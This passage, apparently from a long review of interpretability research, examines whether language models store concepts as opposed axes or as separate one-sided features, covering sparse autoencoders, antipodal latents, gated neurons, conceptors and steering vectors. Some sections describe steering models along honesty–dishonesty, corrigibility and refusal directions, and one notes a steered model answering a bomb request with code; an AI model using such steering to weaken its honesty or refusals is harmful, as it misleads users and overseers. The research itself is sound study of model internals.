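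They extracted 6,144 concepts from each of several image, text and audio models. They compared these concepts with the latents of several kinds of sparse autoencoder, using 874 labelled attributes such as the artist of a painting or whether a word names a person. For each attribute, they fitted a simple classifier to every concept separately and kept the lowest error, which they call the probe loss. Their method had the lowest loss on 13 of 20 tasks and an average rank of 1.65, against 2.65 for the best sparse autoencoder. In DeBERTa, a text model, its loss for recognising named entities was 0.067, compared with 0.078 for the best autoencoder.

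Film reviews were the only task whose labels, positive and negative, were opposites. On this task the method came second in both models tested. In DeBERTa its loss was 0.685, against 0.684 for the best autoencoder, and both were close to the 0.693 that comes from guessing. In BART, another text model, its loss was 0.597, against 0.555 for the best autoencoder.

The advantage of using differences also depended on the algorithm. With k-means and no adjustment for skewness, switching from raw activations to differences reduced the loss on DeBERTa's named entities from 0.118 to 0.084. Training a sparse autoencoder on differences instead of activations raised its loss on the same task from 0.084 to 0.109.

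Subtracting the activations of randomly chosen images cannot show whether a concept has one pole or two. Suppose a fraction $p$ of images contain a guitar, and a guitar adds a vector $g$ to the activation. The difference between the activations of two random images then contains $+g$ with probability $p(1-p)$ and $-g$ with the same probability. Otherwise, either both images contain a guitar and $g$ cancels, or neither does. A concept with two poles would produce the same symmetrical pattern.

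Many of the concepts that Cornet and colleagues found, including puppies, paintings of Venice and last names, have no evident opposite. When they subtracted a vector for countries from BART's activations, the model replaced "Rio de Janeiro" with "February" and "country" with "city". These replacements fitted the sentence but showed no sign of an "anti-country" concept. They also steered image captions in Google's Gemma 3 with positivity and negativity as separate concepts. Their algorithm would have treated exactly opposite directions as one, so these two were not exact opposites. The results support differences as a way of finding concepts, but they give little reason to think the concepts come in opposed pairs.

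### Antipodal pairs in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders provide a more direct test, because most of them need a pair of latents to represent both directions along a line. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs in autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The pairs occurred mainly among dense latents, which the paper defines as latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

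Each latent has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines its strength on an input, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction. To measure how nearly a latent has an opposite, Sun and colleagues define an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \mathrm{sim}(e_i, e_j)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(d_i, d_j),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If the encoders of two latents have a similarity of −0.95 and their decoders −0.96, the product is 0.91. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but the team observed no such duplicates.

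The score had a strong positive correlation with density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend held across layers and for two types of autoencoder.

Training the autoencoder could create dense latents by accident. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma's activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. The dense signals must therefore have been in the model's activations, and the pairs indicate that activations extend along these lines in both directions.

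The result fits the calculation by Dorrell and colleagues, in which a pair of channels is worthwhile only for a quantity that is seldom zero. A model always needs information about its position in a text, and some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document. Another pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, so it forms a natural scale from certain to uncertain. In an early layer, one member of a pair fired on words with substantial meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

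Other pairs pointed in opposite directions but did not have opposite meanings. One pair at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma towards each member of the pair and had another model judge which topic the new text resembled. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when it compared the text with examples from the same context, and 71% when the examples came from other contexts. The researchers suggest that such a pair may act as a register that tracks the current topic, in which case its two directions would have no fixed meaning. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

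### Neurons that can add or subtract

A sparse autoencoder is a separate model, so researchers have also studied the language model's own components. Each neuron in a layer computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector $w$ by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

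In many recent models the number is a product of two terms:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}},$$

where $g$, the gate, and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the stream. If $g = 3$, the gate is open and SiLU gives about 2.86. With $u = 2$ the neuron adds $5.7w$, and with $u = -2$ it subtracts $5.7w$. If $g = -3$, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the neuron contributes little whatever the value of $u$. A single gated neuron can therefore push the stream both ways along one line.

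Not every neuron necessarily uses this ability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" when a text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so "John" corresponds to $-w$. The vector $w$ is the reverse of a direction the neuron uses, and need not represent any concept.

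Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, explain a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and inneratom-ai plans to test it independently. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a related model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This resembles the visual neurons with an exciting and a suppressing feature, whose two ends were each consistent but usually not opposites. Counting poles separately allows for the same arrangement in language models.

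Opposition can also occur between what a neuron detects and what it adds. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers From Their Input-Output Functionality* compares the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. Some neurons add roughly the direction they detect, while others reduce it. The first kind outnumbers the second in the early-middle layers. A neuron that reduces what it detects weakens one signal, which doesn't require a second concept.

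Negative numbers also matter at an earlier stage of the computation. A pre-activation is a neuron's weighted sum before a function such as SiLU transforms it. Older networks often used a function that sets every negative pre-activation to zero, and researchers kept focusing on large positive values after smoother functions replaced it. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the negative range. They selected a small set of neurons that respond differently to similar inputs and whose outputs have a distribution far from a bell curve. They then set only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero.

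The models became much worse at predicting text and at two tests of grammar. Doing the same to a much larger number of other neurons, enough to harm text prediction equally, left performance on the grammar tests largely intact. This second intervention did more damage than the first on tests unrelated to grammar. Together, these results make it unlikely that the first intervention simply weakened the whole model.

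Negative values thus carry information, but not necessarily the opposite of what positive values carry. An earlier version of the work, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), reports that the neurons mainly separate words such as determiners and prepositions by giving similar inputs different negative values. For these distinctions, zero is not a neutral point between two meanings.

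### Axes of meaning

The best-known semantic example is sentiment. In 2023 Curt Tigges, later a co-author of the Goodfire paper, and colleagues found that one direction captured most of the sentiment in a range of language models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Removing this direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, so the model was using it. Lee and colleagues report that such effects are usually strongest in the middle layers. They also cite later work that found a similar axis from liberal to conservative political views.

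Even so, a useful axis can arise from two one-sided features. Let neutral text have the activation $m$, positive text $m + p$ and negative text $m + n$. The difference of means is

$$(m + p) - (m + n) = p - n.$$

If the model stores sentiment on one scale, $n$ points opposite to $p$. If it stores praise and complaint as separate features, $p$ and $n$ may be perpendicular. In both cases, $p - n$ separates the two kinds of text and removing it does damage, so neither result distinguishes them. Measuring $p$ and $n$ from the midpoint between the averages doesn't either, because two averages always lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. Measuring both from neutral text would, because their cosine similarity should then be near −1 for a single scale and near 0 for separate features.

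Researchers may also miss a real opposition if they choose the wrong poles. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer. Players take turns, so black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a fixed direction for colour cannot match that change of sign.

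Language models seem to use some axes for many judgments. Work published in 2025 reported that models' judgments share an axis of valence, or how good or bad something is. In the same year, Austin Kozlowski and colleagues took pairs of antonyms, subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, as in "kind" minus "cruel", and measured where other words fell along the resulting line. The positions correlated highly with human ratings of the same words. The researchers used many pairs of antonyms, but the positions could be reduced to about three dimensions with little loss of information, much as human ratings can in psychological surveys.

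This supports opposed axes more strongly than sentiment alone, because people's judgments provide an independent check on both ends of each scale. It also means that the axes overlap. If $u$ and $v$ are two axes of length 1, moving an embedding by $\alpha u$ changes its score on $v$ by

$$\alpha\, u^{T} v = \alpha \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For example, if the axes for kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly had a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving a word two units towards "kind" would also move it 1.2 units towards "beautiful". Kozlowski and colleagues found side effects of this form, in proportion to the cosine similarity. The subtraction can thus find the intended opposites and still yield a vector that changes several other qualities.

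### One pair of opposites and opposition in general

An axis from kind to cruel represents one pair of antonyms. It does not follow that a model has a general code for oppositeness, a single vector that turns any word into its antonym. Simple arithmetic excludes such a vector. Suppose that adding $t$ to "hot" gives "cold". Since the opposite of "cold" is "hot", adding $t$ again must lead back to the start:

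$$\text{hot} + t + t = \text{hot}, \qquad \text{so } t = 0.$$

Park and colleagues avoid this problem for the relation between male and female by giving it an order. Antonymy has no such order. Researchers can impose one, for instance by always subtracting the less pleasant word, but the resulting shared direction may represent pleasantness rather than antonymy.

Reversing a word's position along an axis would turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", but the axis differs from word to word. "Hot" and "cold" differ only in temperature, which is unrelated to the difference between "kind" and "cruel". Work in 2026 found no simple direction that captures antonymy in general, and searches for sparse autoencoder latents that respond to antonyms have given weak or mixed results. A model can still name opposites without such a direction, because its later layers can combine the request for an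 opposite with the particular word.

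## The view that concepts are separate, one-sided features

On a rival view, each concept has its own direction and a strength of zero or more. For example, a text can contain no praise or some praise, but not a negative amount, and complaint is a separate feature with its own direction. Psychologists have similarly disagreed about whether good and bad feelings are ends of one scale or quantities that vary separately. According to *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), recent research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the one-sided approach and gave each of 171 emotions its own vector.

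On this view every activation is a constant plus a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $z_i \ge 0$, which is also the form that a sparse autoencoder assumes. When we subtract one average from another, the constant cancels and leaves

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\right) f_i ,$$

where $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the average strengths of feature $i$ in the two sets. No text contains a negative amount of anything, but the difference vector does, because every feature that is stronger in the second set enters with a minus sign.

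### One feature minus another

Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers, with praise in the direction $f_1$ = (1, 0), complaint in the direction $f_2$ = (0, 1), and neutral text at (0, 0). If the first set contains praise at strength 1 and the second contains complaint at strength 1, the difference of their means is $v = f_1 - f_2$ = (1, −1).

| Text | Activation | $v$ added | $v$ subtracted |
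|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Praise | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Complaint | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

Adding $v$ to a complaint removes the complaint feature and adds the praise feature, as intended. Neutral text has no complaint to remove, so adding $v$ sets complaint to −1, a value that no text produces. The effect depends on the later layers. If they respond to complaint only above some threshold, −1 has the same effect as 0, and the vector only adds praise. If they take a weighted sum, −1 pushes the output away from complaint, and the model must process an activation unlike any from its training.

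Subtracting $v$ from neutral text gives (−1, 1), so the model starts to complain. The complaint comes from the $-f_2$ term already in $v$, so this result doesn't show that complaint is the reverse of praise.

A vector made by subtracting neutral text from praise contains only $f_1$. Subtracting this vector from praise gives neutral text, and subtracting it from neutral text gives (−1, 0), which contains no complaint. If the model instead stored sentiment on a single scale with neutral text in the middle, subtracting the vector from neutral text would produce complaint. A reversal test can therefore distinguish the two views only if the vector comes from a comparison with neutral text.

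Mixed reviews provide another check. A review with both features has the activation (1, 1), whose dot product with $v$ is 0, the same as for neutral text. A probe made from $v$ therefore gives the same output for strong mixed feelings as for no feelings, even though the two activations are far apart.

### Two unrelated features on one line

The reverse of a feature's direction may also belong to a different feature. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explored this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition means storing more features than an activation has entries. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

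$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and only two numbers to hold them, the outcome depended on how often each feature was present. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two exactly antipodal pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

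An antipodal pair works because its members rarely occur together. With two features on one line,

$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad x_1' = \max(h, 0), \qquad x_2' = \max(-h, 0).$$

If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, the network recovers both exactly. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, then $h = 0.3$, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0. But if each feature independently appears in 5% of texts, both appear in only 0.25%, so sharing a line saves a dimension and rarely causes this error.

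The formulas match those of the two-channel code for red and green, but the two features here may be unrelated, while the two colour channels describe one quantity. If the Golden Gate Bridge and Hebrew script were represented by opposite directions on one line, subtracting the bridge's direction from the activations for ordinary text would make later layers respond as if the text were in Hebrew.

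Elhage and colleagues also found that their toy networks tended to place features on opposite sides of a line when those features seldom occurred together. Praise and complaint seldom occur in the same sentence, so a network could learn them as separate features and still store them as opposites. Subtracting a praise vector from neutral text would then produce complaint, just as it would if praise and complaint were two ends of a single scale. Results from toy networks show only that such an arrangement can arise. The nearest counterparts in real language models are the antipodal pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found, and some of those pairs did not have opposite meanings.

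### Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

If a steering vector is a sum of features, a sparse autoencoder might be able to list them. Early attempts gave mixed results. In GPT-2-XL, some of the listed latents seemed irrelevant to the behaviour, and removing them sometimes improved the steering. In another experiment, vectors rebuilt from the latents were much worse than the originals at tasks such as making a model translate English into Spanish.

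Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, traced the problem to two causes. They used CAA to make a corrigibility vector from 340 contrast pairs at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then ran it through a public autoencoder for that layer.

The first cause is that a steering vector does not resemble the activations on which the autoencoder trained. The encoder computes each latent's strength as

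$$z_i = \sigma(w_i^{T}a + c_i),$$

where $\sigma$ sets low or negative values to zero and $c_i$ is a constant. A steering vector is much shorter than a typical activation, so the constants dominate. To demonstrate this, Mayne and colleagues also decomposed a vector of zeros, which contains no features. Four of its five strongest latents were also among the five strongest for the corrigibility vector. The top latent had a strength of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

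Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. All activations share some default content that makes ordinary activations strongly negative along the direction of that top latent, and the encoder learned a large positive constant to compensate. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes this content, and scaling the result doesn't restore it, but the encoder still adds the constant.

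The second cause is that the autoencoder cannot give a latent a negative strength. Of the latents active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. These should enter the vector with a minus sign, but the autoencoder sets them to zero, so about half of the relevant features disappear from the list.

An autoencoder can also attribute a missing feature's contribution to a different feature. One latent was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, and the autoencoder gave it a strength of 0.00. A second latent, which rarely fired on either kind of prompt, had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the first. When both vectors have length 1, subtracting the first gives a component of +0.82 along the second, so the autoencoder listed the second as part of corrigibility.

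Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing the activations on each side and then subtracting the lists of strengths. Every input would then be an ordinary activation, and the result could have negative entries, but the errors of the two decompositions would add up. Their argument about signs assumes the one-sided view. If activations are non-negative sums of features, then difference vectors must contain negative amounts, but the argument doesn't show that activations are such sums.

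*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) drops the premise that features are one-sided. It shows that the encoders of the usual autoencoders amount to one step of a standard optimisation method, whose penalty both limits the number of active latents and forbids negative strengths. If negative strengths are allowed, the encoder keeps the $k$ strengths with the largest absolute values. From candidate strengths of 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 with $k = 2$, an ordinary encoder keeps 3 and 1, while the new one keeps −5 and 3. In one example, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across seven probing and steering tasks in four language models, the new autoencoder outperformed two common non-negative types and did at least as well as the difference of means.

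*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also permits negative strengths, arguing that using two latents for a two-sided axis doubles the number needed and can split a single feature in half. Both papers make clear that ordinary latents are one-sided because of the tool's design, so finding separate latents for "man" and "woman" is not evidence that the model stores them separately.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, kept the strengths non-negative but trained a small autoencoder on differences between activations. They matched each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples, then subtracted the negative activation from the positive one. A feature $f_2$ that occurs only in the negative examples therefore always enters with a minus sign, and the autoencoder can learn $-f_2$ as a separate latent.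 When they decomposed a vector for unsafe answers, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing these produced targeted changes in the model's behaviour.

### Poles and topics

A signed latent is not proof of a single scale either, because we can rewrite any two features as a shared part and a signed difference. With $p$ and $n$ again as the shifts from neutral text to positive and negative text, define

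$$t = \frac{p+n}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{p-n}{2}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad p = t + d, \quad n = t - d.$$

Adding $d$ steers towards one pole, while adding $t$ steers towards the topic, here having feelings of either kind. If the poles are exact opposites, $t = 0$ and there is no topic vector. If $p$ and $n$ are perpendicular and equally long, $t$ and $d$ are equally long too. The usual difference of means, $p - n = 2d$, discards $t$ in both cases.

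Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering on sentiment, political leaning and depression. For the topic they averaged the activations over both poles and subtracted the average for unrelated sentences. They also used a conceptor, a filter that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is large and weakens the others. If $R$ is the average of $xx^{T}$ over the activations $x$, the conceptor is

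$$C = R\,(R + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The filter multiplies the part of an activation along each main direction of $R$ by $r/(r+\lambda)$, where $r$ is the average squared size of the activations along that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $r = 9$ keeps 90% of its strength and one with $r = 0.25$ keeps 20%. A steering vector shifts every input in the same direction, whereas the filter's effect depends on what the input's activation already contains. If the filter preserves the direction that connects the two poles, positive text can stay positive and negative text can stay negative.

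They ran a direct reversal on sentiment in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the share of prompts on which steering raised the answer's score for the prompt's own pole.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor from both poles | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Reversing the vector reversed its effect almost perfectly, but this is expected under both views because the vector was derived from both poles. The conceptor did not suppress either pole, although its result of 0.48 on negative prompts is no better than changes made in random directions would achieve.

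Steering with the topic vector had little effect. On 500 new prompts, it won 56% of comparisons for sentiment in both Gemma models, and 48–55% for politics and depression. The conceptor won 68% and 72% for sentiment, but only 53–60% for the other two concepts.

On political multiple-choice questions, the conceptor steered the smaller Gemma model towards politics as a topic rather than towards one pole, and the model's existing leaning largely determined which side it chose. Each question had a left-wing, a right-wing and two neutral options. Without steering, the model chose the left-wing option 70% of the time and a neutral one about 8% of the time. With the conceptor, it chose the left-wing option 84% of the time and never chose a neutral one. When the prompt began with "You are a republican", the conceptor raised left-wing choices from 50.3% to 54.0% and right-wing choices from 44.0% to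 46.0%.

### Neutral sentences as the comparison

In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the same team allows a more informative test by expressing each topic in several ways. The sentences about a film are "I found the film wonderfully engaging", "I found the film painfully dull", "I watched the film in the evening" and "I had no strong feelings about the film". The political sentences support a left-wing policy, support a right-wing one, describe the debate or express indecision. The depression sentences describe a symptom, explicitly state that it is absent, describe ordinary functioning or describe flourishing. There are 24 topics for each concept, and the researchers tested five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

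They first made a difference vector from some topics and measured how much of the corresponding difference on other topics lay along it. If left and right were ends of one general scale, the left–right difference should be similar for health insurance and other policies. But the vector accounted for only 2–33% of the squared length of the left–right difference on new topics, depending on the model. For the difference between left-wing support and a neutral description, the figure was 57–65%.

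Sentiment showed a similar pattern in four of the five models, with 22–41% for positive against negative and 76–93% for positive against "no strong feelings". In the fifth model, OLMo 3 7B, both figures were below 20%. For depression, the figures were 20–34% against flourishing and 29–89% against an explicit denial of symptoms.

These results are evidence against a general axis between the poles, at least in the middle layers, where the activations were collected. They are weaker evidence for one-sided features. If neutral sentences on different topics share a phrase such as "I have not settled on a policy preference", that phrase may be why the vector transfers between topics.

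A second experiment comes closer to the reversal test that distinguishes the two views. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained a linear classifier to score where activations fall between two poles, then moved the activations by equal distances along different vectors. If the poles were ends of a single scale with neutral text in the middle, "positive minus neutral" and "positive minus negative" would point the same way, and equal steps should change the score equally. On average across models and concepts, the vector between the poles raised the score by 0.294 standard units, while the vector from neutral raised it by only 0.055. In Qwen 2.5 3B, adding "left minus neutral" moved the score slightly to the right.

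Perpendicular features would explain only part of the gap. If the poles were perpendicular and equally strong, and the classifier scored activations along the line between them, the vector from neutral should have about 71% of the full effect, since the cosine of 45° is 0.71. The observed 19% suggests that most of the shift from neutral is either content that both poles share or a difference in wording.

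Another measurement suggests that the two poles share content. The team made a topic vector by averaging both poles and subtracting the neutral average. In 119 of 120 fits, both poles lay on the topic's side of the halfway point. Exactly opposite shifts from neutral would cancel in the average and leave no topic vector. But this count doesn't establish the angle between the two shifts, because even a small shared part can put both poles on the same side.

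The classifier also shows that a reversal in score can mean little. It gives each activation a single score, so subtracting a vector must lower that score by exactly as much as adding the vector raises it. The lower score does not show whether there is less praise or more complaint.

To strengthen both poles at once, the change has to depend on the input. One option is to move each activation further from the midpoint $c$ between the poles, along the line $u$ that joins them:

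$$h' = h + k\,u\,u^{T}(h - c).$$

Positive activations then move one way and negative ones the other. On average, this raised the correct pole's score on both sides in all 30 combinations of model, concept and neutral reference. A conceptor with 20 directions, fitted to both poles, did the same. It improved the scores for both poles in 56 of 60 individual fits, compared with 38 for the single line. Conceptors fitted to one pole and neutral text succeeded in only 7 of the 30 combinations.

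The scores did not predict well what the models wrote. The team gave each model 596 new inputs and had another model judge whether the steered answer expressed the input's own pole more strongly than the unsteered answer did. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the steered answer won, averaged over the five models, with ties counted as losses.

| Method | Positive | Negative | Left | Right | Depression | Wellbeing |
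|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means added | 16.3 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Moved away from the midpoint | 11.0 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Conceptor, all directions | 55.5 | 47.2 | 40.2 | 32.5 | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| Conceptor, one direction | 58.4 | 52.5 | 41.3 | 34.8 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Prompt asking for more | 83.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 90.6 | 50.2 |

Moving activations away from the midpoint had worked in every combination when measured by the classifier, but it rarely changed the text noticeably. The difference of means won almost as often on negative inputs as on positive ones, although it should have moved one group toward its own pole and the other away. Its effect at the strength used here was too weak to test for reversal. A conceptor with a single direction did slightly better than the full one, so steering these concepts did not require many directions.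 Asking the model for a stronger expression worked better than any form of steering on every pole except wellbeing.

### Training opposite signs to have opposite effects

We can also train an intervention to reverse, rather than test whether a vector happens to do so. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses a coefficient $\alpha$ to control changes to a model's weights, where +1 and −1 should have opposite effects and 0 leaves the model unchanged. The training data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and stop before the model answers.

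Let $d_0$ be the difference between the honest and dishonest activations in the unchanged model, and let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the changes in that difference at $\alpha = +1$ and $\alpha = -1$. The central term of the training objective is

$$\cos(\delta_+, d_0)\cdot\cos(\delta_-, d_0).$$

Suppose one setting widens the difference and the other narrows it, with cosines of 0.8 and −0.7. The product is then −0.56. If both settings widen the difference, the product is positive. Training pushes the product down. Two further constraints keep the text coherent and require the model's preferences at +1 and −1 to fall on opposite sides of its original ones. The method does not determine which sign corresponds to honesty, so Clark checks this afterwards on a small set of examples.

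The test, run on Gemma 3 1B, used 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values, plus 40 control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours. The score in the table rises with changes in the intended direction and falls with wrong changes or changes to the control answers.

| Method | Score | Honesty answers changed | Changed the wrong way | Control answers changed |
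|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| "You are honest/dishonest" | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Activation addition | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More elaborate prompts written by another model scored 13.0. AntiPaSTO also beat them on four of the five other values tested, including ambition and friendliness, but lost on courage.

The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that the intervention changed nearly half of the control answers, a larger share than for honesty itself. In OLMo 3 7B Think, the log-odds of the honest answer rose from −0.2 at $\alpha = -1$ to 0.6 at $\alpha = +1$, which is the intended reversal. But the log-odds of the correct answer in arithmetic rose even more, from −0.3 to 0.7. Changing the sign reversed the effect, but the intervention acted on something broader than honesty, so a successful reversal does not show that an intervention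 has isolated its concept.

The result shows that the model can be moved in both directions, which is enough for someone who only wants to control it. It does not show that the model had an honesty scale before training. The objective rewards opposition directly, and part of the weight adjustment is a rotation that a negative $\alpha$ exactly undoes, so the method could turn two one-sided features into the ends of a usable control.

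Failures are also hard to interpret. With default settings, the method often failed on models above 4 billion parameters. After a search for better settings, it scored 43.9 on Gemma 3 12B and 25.7 on Qwen3 14B, but at most 9.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

One sign often worked better than the other, but this does not necessarily mean that the feature is one-sided. Clark examined 500 runs and found that the stronger sign was consistent across random starting points for only 8% of questions. Most of the asymmetry therefore came from the training run and may have had nothing to do with how the model stores honesty. An ordinary steering vector can also fail to reverse because the model's answers are already near one end of the range, or because later layers ignore values below a threshold.

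## The view that a direction has no fixed meaning

A direction should keep its meaning whether concepts are opposed scales or one-sided features. If a direction represents praise, a longer vector should mean more praise, and adding a vector for another concept should give both concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (John Hewitt, 2026) presents two experiments in which steering vectors do not behave this way.

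### Two counterexamples

Hewitt tests two parts of the linear representation hypothesis in turn. Chris Olah of Anthropic described them in July 2024 as "intensity as scaling" (a vector's length represents the feature's strength) and "composition as addition" (features are combined by adding their vectors).

Hewitt makes steering vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector's entries in many small steps to improve a score. In outline, a score of the kind he uses is

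$$\log P_v(y \mid x) - \beta D,$$

where $P_v(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the steered model gives to a desired response $y$ to a request $x$. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered model's probabilities have moved from a reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving them. One task is to make the model write with negative sentiment. Its examples pair a request, such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, with a response of the desired kind. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because ordinary responses already lean positive.

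In the first experiment, he trained a single vector $v$ and found four multipliers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$ such that adding $\alpha_i v$ steers a model for task $i$ but not for the other three. Scaling the vector therefore changes which behaviour appears, which contradicts the idea that scaling changes only a behaviour's intensity.

In the second, he trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task, which contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their effects.

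Hewitt's experiments use common language models and common steering goals, so they are closer to everyday steering than earlier counterexamples were. Hewitt cites one from 2024, in which Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences. The networks learned an "onion-like" code, in which a vector's scale indicated an item's position in the sequence.

He accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but he advises researchers to stop relying on linearity, to expect that a network may respond to any intervention in a complex way, and to test each intervention thoroughly.

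### How linear features could give the same results

Both results are possible even if the model stores concepts linearly. Suppose four tasks and an ordinary answer each have a score that changes linearly with the multiplier, and the model produces whichever has the highest score. The table shows an invented example.

| Multiplier | Ordinary answer | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
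| 0 | **0** | −1 | −3 | −6 | −10 |
| 1.5 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 4 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | **8** |

The vector contains some of all four tasks. Task 4 gains the most from each increase in length but starts furthest behind, so it overtakes the others only when the vector is long. This explanation works only if the tasks compete for the same output. If a text could carry out several of them at once, some later layer would have to respond to a vector of medium length but not to a longer one.

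A similar mixture can reproduce the second experiment. Let a model have three perpendicular features, one for each task, and let a behaviour appear only when its feature is stronger than 0.8. Take

$$v_1 = (1, -0.5, 0.5), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5, 1, 0.5), \qquad v_1 + v_2 = (0.5, 0.5, 1).$$

The first vector produces only task 1 and the second only task 2. In their sum, features 1 and 2 fall below the threshold and feature 3 rises above it. All three features are ordinary directions here, but $v_1$ is not the direction of feature 1.

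Such examples do not justify the usual interpretation of a steering vector. Someone who tested $v_1$ at only one length would see only task 1 and would naturally label $v_1$ the vector for task 1. Hewitt's results show that this inference is unsafe, regardless of the mechanism behind them.

### Hundreds of directions with one effect

Conversely, an earlier LessWrong post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), described hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, write code.

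The work began with a method by Andrew Mack and Alex Turner that needs no examples of a concept. It searches for a vector of fixed length that causes a large change at a later layer when added at an early one. One such vector, added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python, so that when asked how to build a bomb, it wrote a Python class named "Bomb".

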